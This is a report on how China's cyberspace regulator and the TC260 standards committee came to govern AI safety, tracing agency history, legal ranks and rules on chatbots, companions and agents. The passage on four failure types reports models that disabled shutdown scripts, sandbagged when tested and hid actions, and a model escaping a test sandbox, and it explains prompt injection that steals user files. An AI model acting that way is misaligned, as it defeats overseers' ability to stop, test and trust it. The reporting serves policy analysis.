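# How China's Cyberspace and Security Agencies Came to Run AI Safety

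## What "anquan" covers and which agencies regulate AI in China

China regulates AI safety mainly through agencies it built for the internet. The main regulator is the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which polices online content and the handling of data. A cybersecurity standards committee called TC260 drafts most of the national AI safety standards, and police and state-security bodies take part in its work. In 2023, Britain and the United States instead gave the testing of advanced models to new AI safety institutes. Researchers disagree about how much China's arrangement has shaped what its officials mean by "AI safety". Part of the disagreement is over the Chinese word anquan, which can mean either "safety" or "security".

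### One word for safety and security

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both safety, which is protection from accidents, and security, which is protection from adversaries. Speakers rely on context to show which is meant, as when they use it for food safety or national security. Sheehan (2024) points out in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing* that in AI policy this double meaning blurs the line between the extreme risks that foreign researchers usually have in mind and a much wider set of worries, from hacked models to politically sensitive text. Some translators write "safety/security" when they cannot tell which one an author meant.

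Official translators have to choose between "safety" and "security" for anquan, and they are not consistent. TC260 publishes a non-binding list of AI risks and countermeasures, now in its third version. The first, *AI Safety Governance Framework (V1.0)*, has "safety" in its title, but its first principle puts "equal emphasis on development and security". Both words translate anquan. When the committee released that version in September 2024, the state newspaper China Daily (2024) described it as a framework on "artificial intelligence security". CADE's *China releases version 2.0 of AI security governance framework* (2025), a news note from a digital-policy project, also uses "security" for the second version. The official cover of TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) uses "safety".

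Chinese AI companies have avoided choosing between "safety" and "security" in English by using both. In December 2024 China's major AI companies signed a pledge whose Chinese title has only anquan, while the English version has "AI safety and security", according to the China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese media and propaganda. The English title of the July 2025 successor pledge, reprinted by 汪 (2025) in *《中国人工智能安全承诺框架》发布*, reverses the order to "Security and Safety". A foreign ministry spokesperson also used both ideas in one sentence in September 2026, promising to hold "the bottom line of security" and to keep AI "safe, reliable and controllable", according to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings Over Risks To Humanity* (2026).

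So the English word on a document's cover is weak evidence of its contents, and readers have to check the context. Sheehan did this with a July 2024 decision in which the Communist Party's leaders called for oversight systems to ensure the "safety" of AI. The clause appears in a passage on public safety, after food, drugs and biological hazards and directly after cybersecurity, while AI-generated content comes up in another part of the document. Sheehan concluded that the leaders meant large-scale threats to the public, though official commentaries in the following weeks were inconsistent about which ones. He read the older slogan "safe/secure, reliable and controllable" differently, because for years its context had pointed to national security and sovereign control over the technology.

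The China Media Project applied much the same method to the companies' pledge but reached a different conclusion. Ten of the 17 signatories had contributed to a government standard on generative AI whose list of 31 risks begins with violations of "core socialist values". The project therefore interpreted the pledge as a promise to put political security first, regardless of how foreign readers understood the English.

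### Four ways a chatbot can fail

In AI policy, anquan covers at least four concerns, and a chatbot can fail on any one of them while doing fine on the rest.

Content security means keeping illegal or politically forbidden material out of what a service publishes or a model generates. In 2025 the China Media Project asked three Chinese models, in English, to recommend exchange programmes for preserving the culture of the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people of western China. The models from Zhipu and DeepSeek returned a stock statement about the government's care for ethnic cultures and named no programme. Alibaba's Qwen3 named some, along with praise for official efforts. A set of sample test questions, marketed as a supplement to the generative AI standard, treats the subject as a threat to national unity, so a chatbot that simply answered would have failed by that measure.

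Data security concerns the information that goes into a system and may come out again. TC260 warns in version 3.0 of its Framework that personal details from training data can stay hidden in a model's parameters. Data security fails when a user gets a chatbot to reveal a stranger's phone number, or when personal details are collected without permission.

Network security, also translated as cybersecurity, is protection against people who attack computer systems. For example, an attacker might hide a command in a web page. A chatbot that reads the page for a user could then follow the command and send the user's files to the attacker. Engineers call this an injection attack, and TC260 lists it alongside tampering with a model's parameters and planting back doors.

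A model can behave unsafely without being attacked. TC260 cites industry reports of models that kept working after being ordered to shut down, in some cases by rewriting or disabling the shutdown script. Other models in these reports detected that they were being tested and deliberately performed worse or hid what they had done. A chatbot can disable its shutdown script to finish a task without leaking data or producing illegal content, so filters for forbidden words would not catch it.

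Real incidents can fit more than one of these categories. In August 2026 Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, bypassed a sandbox (a sealed-off test environment) at Britain's AI Security Institute, according to The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). A network operator would see an intrusion, while someone asking why the model did it would see a behaviour problem. TC260's Framework 3.0 includes both kinds of risk. It lists models that seize system access without authorisation under defects of the model, and agents that launch cyberattacks on their own under threats to network security.

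Earlier documents mixed the categories even more. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, translated TC260's 2024 requirements for generative AI and counted more than 30 risks. The requirements cover algorithmic bias and leaks of personal information, and also include guidance on answering questions about China's political system and a check on the hardware supply chain. Chinese specialists know that the older categories fit AI badly. *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026), from CAICT, a research academy under the industry ministry, says that AI safety differs from traditional network and data security in that risks arise in more kinds of places, testing is harder, and established management methods do not carry over well.

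### Alignment research and loss of control

Alignment research is technical work to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, including when the systems are very capable and unsupervised. It is hard because good behaviour in a test does not prove good behaviour elsewhere, especially if the model can distinguish the test from real use. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) divides building trustworthy systems into defining a system's purpose, building it, and verifying that it works as specified. Alignment researchers have unsolved problems at each stage.

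The word "alignment" appears in Chinese policy, but it doesn't always refer to what alignment researchers study. In one entry of Framework 3.0, TC260 warns that insufficient safety alignment during training leaves a model without a real grasp of safety rules, which is close to what alignment researchers worry about. In another, it uses the term for what is largely a content security concern, warning that false or biased training text damages a model's "value alignment" and may lead it to produce illegal information.

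Loss of control, in the strict sense, means that people can no longer correct, limit or stop an AI system. This phrase, too, is sometimes used more loosely. A May 2026 policy lists "operational loss of control" as a risk of AI agents, which are programs that plan and carry out tasks in many steps, and calls for developers to get better at detecting, blocking and undoing improper actions. That risk could include an agent that deletes the wrong folder but is still easy to switch off. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) quotes a passage from Framework 2.0 about "loss of control" over knowledge of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. The danger there is that terrorists could get this knowledge from a model, which may itself still be fully under human control. Elsewhere in Framework 2.0, TC260 addresses loss of control in the strict sense and proposes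 circuit breakers and "one-click control" for extreme situations.

### The doctrine of holistic national security

Chinese officials fit all of this into a doctrine called "holistic national security" (some translators prefer "overall"), which Xi Jinping put forward in April 2014. The State Council Information Office's *新时代的中国国家安全* (2025), a government white paper on national security, lists twenty fields the doctrine covers, from territory and finance to food and the deep sea, with separate entries for science and technology, networks, data and AI. Political security comes first. The white paper defines its core as the security of the regime and the political system, and most fundamentally the Communist Party's hold on power, and it instructs officials to keep non-political risks from turning into political ones. A later passage groups network, data and AI security under one heading and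 calls for a system to supervise and assess AI safety. In *Fully Implement the Overall National Security Outlook*, Chen, the head of state security, counted the growth of security law and regulation among the doctrine's main achievements in its first ten years. For an official working under this doctrine, a chatbot's answer about Taiwan is a matter of political security, the highest-ranked field of national security.

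### The agencies and their lines of authority

Six bodies matter most.

- The CAC issues most of China's binding AI rules. It is a party office and a state agency at once, with two names for one staff, and it answers to the party's Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission.
- TC260, in full National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity, drafts standards. On paper it belongs to the Standardization Administration of China, but it wrote the Framework under the CAC's guidance, and Sheehan and Singer place it under the CAC outright.
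- CNCERT, the national computer emergency response centre, deals with cyber incidents and also sits under the CAC. It led the drafting of Framework 2.0.
- The Ministry of Public Security (MPS) is the national police ministry, under the State Council, China's cabinet. In June 2026 its cybersecurity bureau publicised a penalty for someone who had drawn in customers with AI-generated videos of fake police interviews, a case that 植德律师事务所's *人工智能月刊* (2026), a law firm's monthly digest, recorded.
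- The Ministry of State Security (MSS) runs civilian intelligence and counter-intelligence, and it too is a State Council ministry. Its minister, Chen Yixin, warned in September 2026 that advanced American models such as Anthropic's Mythos could endanger China's critical infrastructure.
- The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) oversees the technology industry, and with it CAICT, the academy that led the 2025 safety pledge. It answers to the State Council and takes no orders from the CAC.

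The three ministries and the CAC therefore have adjacent responsibilities, and Sheehan describes several parts of the state as competing for leadership on AI. They also draft documents together. The CAC, the economic planning agency and MIIT jointly issued the May 2026 policy on agents. TC260's *网络安全标准实践指南* (2026), a draft guide to the safe use of AI, had drafters from CNCERT, a CAC support centre and a MIIT institute, as well as from banks and companies such as Huawei and Alibaba.

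### From law to technical guidance

The importance of a Chinese AI document depends on its legal rank. In *AI Policy in China*, a 2024 talk for the Beijing-based group Concordia AI, Ng describes layers that run from binding regulation down to voluntary standards.

In China's legal hierarchy, laws passed by the national legislature rank highest, followed by administrative regulations from the State Council and then departmental rules from ministries and agencies. The *Legislation Law of the People's Republic of China* (2023) governs how each is made. The CAC regulates AI mostly through departmental rules, which are binding and usually have "measures" in the title. In 2023, Chinese companies held back their chatbots for months while the CAC finished its measures on generative AI, then released a number of major products once the measures took effect that August. Newer measures, on AI services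 that imitate human companions, took effect in July 2026, according to *网信产业动态周报* (2026), an industry bulletin from 工业控制系统信息安全技术国家工程研究中心.

The Standardization Law divides national standards into mandatory ones, which companies must follow, and recommended ones, which the state encourages them to adopt. The law's current text has been in force since January 2018, according to NPC Observer's *Standardization Law of the People's Republic of China*. Most of TC260's AI standards are recommended, but work has begun on a mandatory national standard for the safety of AI agents. Brian Tse, Concordia AI's founder, expects it to be the first of its kind in the world.

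Technical guidance has the least legal force. TC260's secretariat issues "practice guides", which it classes as technical documents related to standards. A May 2026 guide on ethics and safety in AI applications "does not create new rules", according to *SAC/TC260(Cybersecurity) Publishes Reference AI Ethics-Safety Guidelines* (2026), a notice from SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standardisation. No version of the Framework has more legal force than these guides.

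In practice, a recommended standard can have binding effect if a binding rule relies on it, as the CAC's rules do on TC260's texts. A company must assess a public chatbot's safety before filing it with the CAC, and Ng reported in 2024 that these assessments largely followed a TC260 technical document from that February. Documents can also move up the hierarchy, as when TC260 began turning the February document into a national standard. The original had told providers to pay attention to long-term risks such as deception and self-replication, without specifying any tests for them. The first draft of the standard, in May 2024, left those risks out. The Framework, which is not binding, discussed them at length that September.

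### A prediction to test

That episode may reflect what the agencies know how to handle, or ordinary caution about writing requirements before good tests for them existed. To distinguish between these explanations, the claim about agencies must be testable. If an agency's existing tools decide what it measures, its AI rules should measure content, data and network faults before they measure model behaviour. Measuring a risk here means setting a test with a method and a pass mark, rather than only listing the risk, and a test counts for more when it is in a document that companies cannot ignore.

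Sheehan and Singer's judgement that control of political content has been the core driver of China's binding AI rules fits the prediction, but it also fits two rival explanations. Chatbots were producing forbidden text well before agents were breaking out of sandboxes, so any regulator might have started with text. And a party that ranks political security first would probably demand content tests from whichever agency held the job. Ng adds a reason to doubt that old tools are much of a constraint. If the CAC came to care about whether models help with biological weapons, it could ask for tests of that through the filings and self-assessments it already runs. The period after 2024 offers better evidence, because failures of model behaviour had become well documented and every agency could see them. The question is whether the CAC and TC260 then wrote tests for whether a model stops when told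 to, or more tests for what it outputs, what data it leaks and who can break into it.

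## How the Cyberspace Administration gained authority over AI

The CAC began as an office for policing websites. Over fifteen years the State Council, the Communist Party and the national legislature added to its powers, and the agency applied them to one new technology after another. By 2023, two sets of CAC rules already covered chatbots, so nobody had to decide which agency should regulate them.

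### From websites to networks, 2011 to 2018

Most of these rules depend on a legal term that is older than the agency. The State Council's *互联网信息服务管理办法* (2000), an administrative regulation, defines an "internet information service" as providing information to users over the internet. Commercial services needed a licence from the telecommunications authorities, while non-commercial ones only had to register. The definition is broad enough to cover personalised video feeds and chatbot answers as well as news websites.

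In May 2011 the State Council's General Office announced a State Internet Information Office to manage online content. According to Xinhua's *China sets up State Internet information office* (2011), its duties included approving online news businesses, directing the online games, video and publishing industries, and punishing websites that broke the law. The office had few resources of its own. According to Chinascope (2011), which summarises Chinese news reports, it was to share a building with the State Council Information Office, the government's publicity arm, under a separate nameplate. The same man headed both offices, and two of his deputies were serving vice-ministers, one from the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and one from the police ministry.

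In early 2014 the party created a Central Leading Group for Cybersecurity and Informatization, chaired by Xi Jinping. The office, known in English as the CAC, became the group's staff as well as a government agency. That August the State Council issued the one-sentence *Notice Concerning Empowering the Cyberspace Administration of China* (2014), which made the CAC responsible for managing internet content nationwide and for supervision and law enforcement. Xinhua's *New office to regulate Internet content in China* (2014) linked the notice to false reports and libel on social media. A notice is a weaker instrument than a regulation, but the State Council sent this one to every province and ministry, and it settled which agency was in charge of content.

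The Cybersecurity Law, which covers the building, running, maintenance and use of networks, extended the agency's work beyond online content when it took effect in June 2017. The legislature's standing committee had adopted it in November 2016 by 154 votes to none, with one abstention. The CAC does not seem to have led the drafting, since NPC Observer (2025) lists the standing committee's own legal staff as the principal drafter. Article 9 of the current text (National People's Congress Standing Committee, *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China*, 2025) makes the national cyberspace authorities responsible for coordinating and supervising cybersecurity work, while the telecommunications and police authorities act within their own fields.

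Even so, the law also covers content. Article 13 bans endangering cybersecurity and, in the same sentence, using networks to incite subversion, spread pornography or fabricate information that disrupts social order. An official applying the law can therefore treat a forbidden post as a cybersecurity matter, just like a hacked server.

The CAC at first used the law mainly against forbidden content, according to *China's Cyberspace Authorities Set to Gain Clout in Reorganization*, a 2018 analysis from DigiChina, a Stanford project on Chinese technology policy. The analysis noted that both of the agency's heads until then had come from the propaganda system, that the CAC depended partly on staff lent by other ministries, and that feuds with MIIT and the police ministry were delaying the law's implementation. The early focus on content fits the idea that an agency given a broad mandate will start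 with the work it knows. But the law had been in force for less than a year, and the CAC was short of technical staff, which gave it practical reasons to leave technical work for later.

The party addressed the shortage in March 2018. Clause 4 of the CCP Central Committee's *Plan for Deepening the Reform of Party and State Agencies* (2018) turned the leading group into the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission. Clause 16 moved the National Computer Network and Information Security Management Center from MIIT to the commission's office, which is the CAC under its party name. MIIT remained responsible for the telecommunications networks and for supporting the centre's infrastructure. Although the plan rearranged state agencies, it is a party document and has no place in the hierarchy of laws.

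The plan does not mention CNCERT, the emergency response centre that later led the drafting of Framework 2.0. DigiChina described the transferred centre as closely associated with CNCERT or essentially the same body. It also said the centre developed tools for the "Great Firewall", which blocks foreign websites. The transfer therefore brought engineers who worked on both censorship and network defence into the CAC.

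### Algorithms, deepfakes and chatbots

The CAC's own AI rules began with algorithms that recommend content. The instruments since then differ a good deal in legal force.

| Date in force | Subject | Issued by | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March 2022 | Recommendation algorithms | CAC, MIIT, police ministry, market regulator | Departmental rules, binding |
| 10 January 2023 | Deep synthesis | CAC, MIIT, police ministry | Departmental rules, binding |
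| 15 August 2023 | Generative AI services | CAC and six other agencies | Departmental rules, binding despite the word "interim" |
| 1 January 2026 | AI clause in the Cybersecurity Law | Standing committee of the legislature | Statute, but the clause puts no duties on companies |
| 15 July 2026 | Human-like companion services | CAC and four other agencies | Departmental rules, binding |
| Issued 8 May 2026 | AI agents | CAC, economic planning agency, MIIT | Policy opinions, which direct officials and set no fines in their safety provisions |

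Recommendation algorithms decide what a user sees next in a feed or a list of search results. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions* (2022) apply to anyone who uses these algorithms to provide internet information services in mainland China. Article 1 cites the Cybersecurity Law and the regulation of 2000 as part of their legal basis. The draft made the CAC the sole administrator. The final version added three agencies, but the CAC kept "overall coordination".

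The main addition was a filing system for services with "public opinion properties" or a capacity for "social mobilisation", meaning roughly that they can sway opinion or get people to act together. Providers must file details of the algorithm, including their own assessment of it, within ten working days of launch. The maximum fine under the provisions is 100,000 yuan (about $14,000), which is trivial for a large platform, so an order to suspend updates would hurt more.

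The provisions also applied the idea of an information service broadly. Article 20 requires companies that use algorithms to dispatch workers, such as delivery platforms, to protect those workers' pay and rest. The CAC, an internet regulator, could write a rule about couriers' hours because couriers get their orders through an app. Article 2 includes "generative or synthetic" algorithms in its definition of recommendation technology, so the CAC could claim authority over generative AI by early 2022.

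The Cyberspace Administration of China made that claim explicit when it regulated deep synthesis, the official term for using deep learning and similar methods to generate or alter text, sound, images and video. Face-swapping and voice cloning are the best-known examples, but the *Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis Internet Information Services* (2022) also list question-and-answer dialogue. The agency's Order No. 12 promulgated the provisions on 25 November 2022, five days before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

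The deep synthesis provisions regulate more of the supply chain than the algorithm rules did. They cover "technical supporters", companies that supply the technology to whoever runs the service. A supporter whose tool generates faces or voices must do a security assessment or hire a specialist to do it. App stores must check that a deep synthesis product has completed its assessment and filing. Providers must label synthetic material that could mislead the public.

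In 2023, seven Chinese central government agencies issued the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, which address generative AI by name. Article 9 holds providers responsible as producers of online information content. A chatbot company is therefore answerable for its model's text as its own publication, whereas a social media company can say that a user wrote the offending post. The Measures also cover how companies develop models. Providers must use training data from lawful sources, take steps to improve its accuracy and diversity, write clear instructions for the people who label it, and check samples of the labelers' work.

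The Measures are less clear about who leads than the two earlier sets of rules, which gave the CAC overall coordination. Article 16 only has each agency act within its own duties. The CAC's lead comes instead from Article 17, which requires services able to sway public opinion to undergo a security assessment and file through the system set up in 2022. Article 20 also lets the CAC notify other bodies to take technical measures against foreign services that break the rules.

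Each set of rules then became part of the legal basis for later ones. In March 2025, the CAC and three other agencies issued labelling requirements in the *Methods for Identifying Synthetic Content Generated by Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Article 1 cites the Cybersecurity Law, the algorithm provisions and the deep synthesis provisions. By then, a rival agency that wanted to take over AI regulation would have had to replace these interlocking rules and a filing system that companies were already using.

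### The AI clause in the Cybersecurity Law

In October 2025 the legislature's standing committee amended the Cybersecurity Law and added a clause on AI, which took effect on 1 January 2026. This time the CAC helped write the text. NPC Observer lists the CAC's party office as a principal drafter, together with the standing committee's legal staff, and the office ran two public consultations before the bill reached the legislature.

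The new Article 20 commits the state, without naming an agency, to support AI research, training data and computing power, to improve ethical norms, and to strengthen risk monitoring, assessment and security supervision. Concordia AI's newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, noted that the article is in the law's chapter on support and promotion and creates no binding obligations for developers. *Safeguarding the Sound Development of Artificial Intelligence Through Rule of Law in Cybersecurity*, by the law professor Zou (2026), gave the article more weight, arguing that it confirms in statute the principles of the deep synthesis and generative AI rules.

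Both can be right, because the clause gives the existing rules the legislature's endorsement without adding to what companies must do. It probably helps the CAC by placing AI supervision inside a law that the CAC coordinates, but MIIT could cite the same clause to justify its own rules.

The amendment's higher fines may matter more to companies. The Library of Congress' *China: Amended Cybersecurity Law Takes Effect* (2026) reports that when ordinary network operators fail in their security duties and the consequences are grave, the maximum fine is now 2 million yuan, up from 100,000. For operators of critical infrastructure, it rose from 1 million to 10 million. The Interim Measures on generative AI take their penalties partly from the Cybersecurity Law, so a chatbot company could face these fines. The examples of grave consequences are a large-scale data leak and the loss of an infrastructure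 system's main functions. An AI agent might cause either, but the company would be fined for the damage to data or networks, regardless of what had gone wrong in the model.

A case reported in the month the amendment took effect shows how the CAC applies older law to AI products. *促进人工智能健康发展* (Jin 2026) describes a Beijing company's app that secretly collected information about which other apps its users installed and removed. It also required unnecessary access to storage for features such as uploading an AI avatar. The authorities treated this as excessive collection of personal information, which they could penalize without any AI rule. They ordered the company to correct it and issued a warning and a fine.

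### Companions and agents

The 2026 rules on companion services deal with a different sort of harm. A chatbot that acts as a friend or lover can leave a lonely teenager dependent on it without producing a forbidden sentence or leaking any data. *China's new AI rules*, from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, argues that such harms go well beyond content moderation and conventional cybersecurity, whereas the earlier Chinese rules had concentrated on content, algorithms and data.

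The CAC and four other agencies issued the final measures on 10 April 2026. According to AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*, they apply to services that offer "continuous emotional interaction", with exceptions for products such as tutoring bots and office assistants. Companies may not offer virtual partners or virtual family members to minors, and they need parental consent for users under 14. For suicide risk, the agencies dropped a requirement in their December 2025 draft that a person take over the conversation. They instead ask companies to take "necessary intervention measures" and contact a guardian or emergency contact.

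The companion measures are evidence against the simple claim that an internet regulator will look only for internet problems. In them, the CAC wrote binding rules on how a model's manner affects a person over weeks or months. But the measures also extend the CAC's earlier work to a new product. The 2022 algorithm provisions already barred companies from leading minors into online addiction and had a separate article on protecting elderly users.

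AI agents are a bigger departure from the old idea of providing information to users, which covers only part of what they do. The May 2026 opinions define them as systems capable of autonomous perception, memory, decision-making, interaction and execution, according to Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026). An agent that pays a bill or deletes a file is acting for the user. In the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions on Standardized Application and Innovative Development* (2026), an official gave the security risks behind the document as privacy leaks and two risks that concern what the system does, unauthorised actions and "behavioral loss-of-control".

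The opinions contain several ideas that the content rules lacked. According to Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents*, a translation with commentary, developers are to distinguish between decisions only the user may make, those that need the user's authorisation, and those the agent may make alone. The user keeps the final say over the agent's autonomous actions. For sensitive sectors and key industries, the CAC and the relevant regulators are to decide where companies may use agents, and to apply filing, testing and product recalls. Recalls are a product safety tool and are unusual for an agency that regulates websites. For everyday entertainment and office work, the agencies would rely mostly on companies' own assessments, reporting and platform rules.

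It is unclear how much of this will become enforceable. "Implementation opinions" tell officials what to work on, but any filing duty or recall has to rest on other laws, rules or standards. For testing agents' security, the agencies promised only to study the technology and explore an evaluation system. According to the commentary in Geopolitechs, many Chinese experts think fears of runaway agents assume unlimited resources and permissions, and that computing quotas, spending limits and shutdown mechanisms would contain them. If officials agree, they may see little need to test whether a model would try to get around such limits.

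### Public services and the research exemption

In the binding rules of 2022 and 2023, the agencies define a technology by the service through which people use it and make the service's provider responsible for its output. The algorithm and deep synthesis provisions use the phrase "internet information services". The Interim Measures refer to services that generate text, images, audio, video or other content for the public, and treat the provider as a producer of online content. A technology defined this way falls within the mandate the State Council gave the CAC in 2014.

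Under Article 2, the Interim Measures do not apply to companies, universities, research institutes and other bodies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. The Chinese law firm Han Kun (2023) compared the final text with the April draft and noted that the agencies had become more tolerant of immature services and put more emphasis on innovation.

The exemption covers models still in training and models that a company uses only internally, for instance to write code or run experiments. Services sold only abroad are also exempt. Selling access through a programming interface is still covered by the rules, since Article 22 counts that as providing a service. The text is less clear about publishing a model's weights, the files that let others run it on their own machines. Chinese legal scholars and industry experts writing in *Science* in 2025 described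 open-sourcing as exempt, according to *AI Safety in China*. They also suggested more caution for frontier models, because of the "extreme risks" of misuse.

Suppose a Chinese company is testing a model before launch and the model breaks out of its sandbox. The Interim Measures do not apply, because the public cannot use the model yet. If the model then attacks another company's systems, the Cybersecurity Law applies, because it requires anyone who operates a network to respond to incidents that endanger cybersecurity and report them. A model that only deceived its testers would not trigger this duty, because it would not threaten a network, and neither instrument would require the company to disclose the result.

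But the exemption ends when a company launches a public service. Officials inspecting the service can then demand an explanation of its training data, labelling rules and algorithms, including work done before the launch. Research also faces some supervision, but under rules led by MIIT. In April 2026, MIIT and nine other institutions issued measures requiring universities, research institutes and companies to have ethics committees review AI projects before they start, as AI Safety in China reports.

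The exemption may have explanations other than an internet regulator's lack of interest in what happens inside a laboratory. Six other agencies signed the Measures, including the science ministry and the economic planners, which had their own reasons to protect research. The European Union's AI Act also exempts research and testing before a product reaches the market, and no internet regulator was in charge of it. Whatever the motive, the exemption means the CAC's filing system gives it no routine view of models during training or internal use, when many of the failures that alignment researchers study can appear.

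### Why China has no general AI law

China has not passed a general AI law, which could change the limits of the Cyberspace Administration's authority over AI or transfer that authority to another agency. *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance*, published by the law-firm guide The Legal 500, describes a "small-incision" approach in which regulators write targeted rules for particular technologies and uses, and base them on existing cybersecurity, data security and privacy laws.

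One advantage of this approach is speed. The generative AI measures went from draft to final text in three months in 2023, and the companion measures took about four, while the amendment to the Cybersecurity Law took three years from first public consultation to adoption. AI Safety in China reports that two state media articles in April 2026 similarly argued that conditions were "not ripe" for a unified law and that a systematic statute would be too rigid for such a fast-moving technology.

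The agencies' old rivalries may also be holding up a general law, which would have to divide AI among the CAC, MIIT, the police and others. The same bodies had fought over the Cybersecurity Law. This is a guess based on their history, though, and the argument about speed could explain much of the delay on its own.

The government is still pursuing AI legislation. In its 2026 work plan, the State Council called for faster progress on laws for the "healthy development" of AI, according to China Policy's *standardising application and innovative development of AI agents*. The plan also covers data, computing power, algorithms, intellectual property, cybersecurity, supply chains and key uses of AI. The State Council could address these areas through one statute or several narrower ones. Meanwhile, the courts are settling some questions. In September 2026, the Supreme People's Court issued opinions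 on AI disputes, including those over face-swapping and voice cloning. Zou presents these opinions as part of the same growing body of law.

Legal scholars have offered the legislature three models. Teams at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences and the China University of Political Science and Law each wrote a comprehensive draft of about 30 pages. The lead drafters of both also co-wrote the *Science* article, which argued for simplifying the existing rules, possibly through a consolidated law. In April 2026 a group at Nanjing University published a 13-page alternative, a "basic law" of general principles with tiers of risk and separate duties for developers, providers, deployers and users.

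The Nanjing draft could bring developers under a general statute while leaving much of the CAC's authority intact. Article 2 leaves the specifics to lower-level instruments such as departmental rules, which the CAC already uses to regulate AI. The draft's list of high-risk activities includes systems capable of large-scale "social mobilization", a term that also appears in the CAC's filing rules.

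## How the cybersecurity standards committee TC260 writes AI safety standards

The CAC's rules require companies to assess their AI services but leave most of the technical detail to TC260. The committee spent its first two decades on subjects such as firewalls, encryption and proof of identity. Since March 2026 it has had a separate working group for AI, chaired by the director of a leading AI laboratory.

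### A committee for information security

TC260 dates from April 2002, according to *National Information Security Standardization Technical Committee*, an entry in the cyber policy database of the UN research institute UNIDIR. The committee still had that original name in April 2020, when the national authorities released 26 of its standards, including one for testing firewalls and another for grading computer systems by the protection they need (SESEC, 2020). By February 2024, "cybersecurity" had replaced "information security" in the name (SESEC, 2024).

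The Standardization Administration is the committee's formal parent, but the CAC supplies the chair. CAC vice minister Wang Xiujun became chair in 2016, when TC260 began its second term, according to *TC260 New Committee Opened To Foreign Participation*, a notice from USITO, a trade group for American technology companies. The seven vice-chairs came from the CAC, MIIT, the police ministry, the China Information Technology Security Evaluation Center, and the agencies for encryption, certification and state secrets. In March 2026 the chair was another CAC deputy head, Wang Jingtao, according to a meeting agenda published by SESEC (2026). Security agencies therefore helped lead the committee ten years before it had an AI group, and did not get their seats because of AI.

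The CAC leads TC260, but the committee's secretariat is at the China Electronics Standardization Institute (CESI), which belongs to MIIT. The committee depends on CESI for its daily work.

Companies, including foreign ones, can join TC260. The 2016 committee had 81 members, up from 48, and four foreign companies received full membership for the first time. The Paypers' *China takes new move in drafting cybersecurity rules* described this more consultative approach as a shift after nearly two years of disputes with Western governments over technology controls. By September 2025 the committee had 112 members, five of them from foreign-funded companies (Intel, IBM, Amazon, Siemens and Schneider), according to SESEC's *Report on TC260 Second Standards Week* (2025).

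Many more organisations take part through the working groups, which discuss the drafts. SESEC's *TC260 Standards Week 2026* (2026) reports that the AI group had 89 members in spring 2026, including the Chinese branches of Microsoft, Dell and Siemens. Concordia AI, which works on the risks of advanced models, has also joined.

### From research report to mandatory standard

TC260 produces several kinds of document. The more force a document has, the more bodies outside the committee have a say in it.

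| Document | Who drafts it | Who approves it | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical research report | The secretariat, with a working group and outside institutes | The secretariat | None |
| Practice guide | Institutes, agencies and companies that the secretariat brings together | The secretariat | Guidance only |
| Recommended national standard | Lead drafters, working through TC260 | The Standardization Administration | Voluntary, unless a binding rule relies on it |
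| Mandatory national standard | Drafters named in the project order, under the agency in charge | The State Council or a body it authorises | Binding |

A research report surveys a field and suggests which standards to write. In the preface to a March 2026 report on AI in industrial robots, TC260's secretariat describes these reports as forward-looking technical references for people who draft standards. A practice guide gives users and companies something to follow until a standard exists. TC260 adopted rules for drafting and managing these guides in October 2024, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted TC260 cybersecurity standards practice guidelines* (2024). The guides can be quick to produce, and the public may get only two weeks to comment.

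A recommended national standard takes longer. A working group first discusses a proposal, and the Standardization Administration decides whether to put the project in its plan. The drafters then write a text, the working group debates it at one of its regular meetings, and the public has 60 days to comment. After review, the Standardization Administration and its parent, the market regulator, release the standard. Standardization Administration of China's *国家标准委关于下达2026年第四批推荐性国家标准计划及相关标准外文版计划的通知* (2026) assigned 571 recommended standards at once to committees across the economy. With that many projects to handle, the administration probably leaves most technical judgements to the committees.

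Under the Standardization Law, a government agency proposes a mandatory standard and is responsible for the drafting, consultation and technical review. The Standardization Administration decides whether the project goes ahead, and the State Council, or a body it authorises, approves the final text. The CAC can therefore propose a binding AI standard and have TC260 draft it, but it cannot order one by itself.

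By April 2026 TC260 had published more than 400 national standards, with over 80 more in development. Drafters can often build on earlier security work. SESEC noted that most of the technical specifications in a batch of 17 projects from February 2024 had counterparts among the police ministry's existing standards. Drafters of AI standards have much less earlier work to build on, at least for the behaviour of models.

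### A working group for AI

Until 2026 most of TC260's AI work went to a special group on emerging technologies, which also dealt with quantum computing. On 20 March 2026 the committee announced a separate AI group, WG9, and invited organisations to apply to join. Digital Policy Alert's *National Cybersecurity Standardisation Technical Committee opened solicitation on membership* (2026) lists the group's tasks as studying the state of AI standards, proposing a system for them and doing related research. SESEC also lists developing the standards.

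The older group still exists and helped to issue the March report on industrial robots, so not all AI work had moved to the new group by then. Translators have not settled on a name for the new group. Concordia AI uses "AI Safety". SESEC calls it a group on "AI Security", but its article on the launch is headed "AI Security Takes Center Stage" in one version and "AI Safety Takes Center Stage" in another, *SAC/TC260 First Standards Week of 2026* (2026).

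Zhou Bowen, director of the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory, chairs the group. His laboratory studies how models fail. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reports that it recently released AgentDoG, a monitoring system that flags unsafe behaviour by AI agents and tries to explain how each agent went wrong. At WG9's first meeting, on 31 March, Zhou called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance", according to *AI Safety in China #26*. He also wanted countries to explore recognising each other's evaluation results.

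The four vice-chairs come from bodies with different skills:

- Zhang Zhen is from CNCERT, whose engineers know how attackers get into systems.
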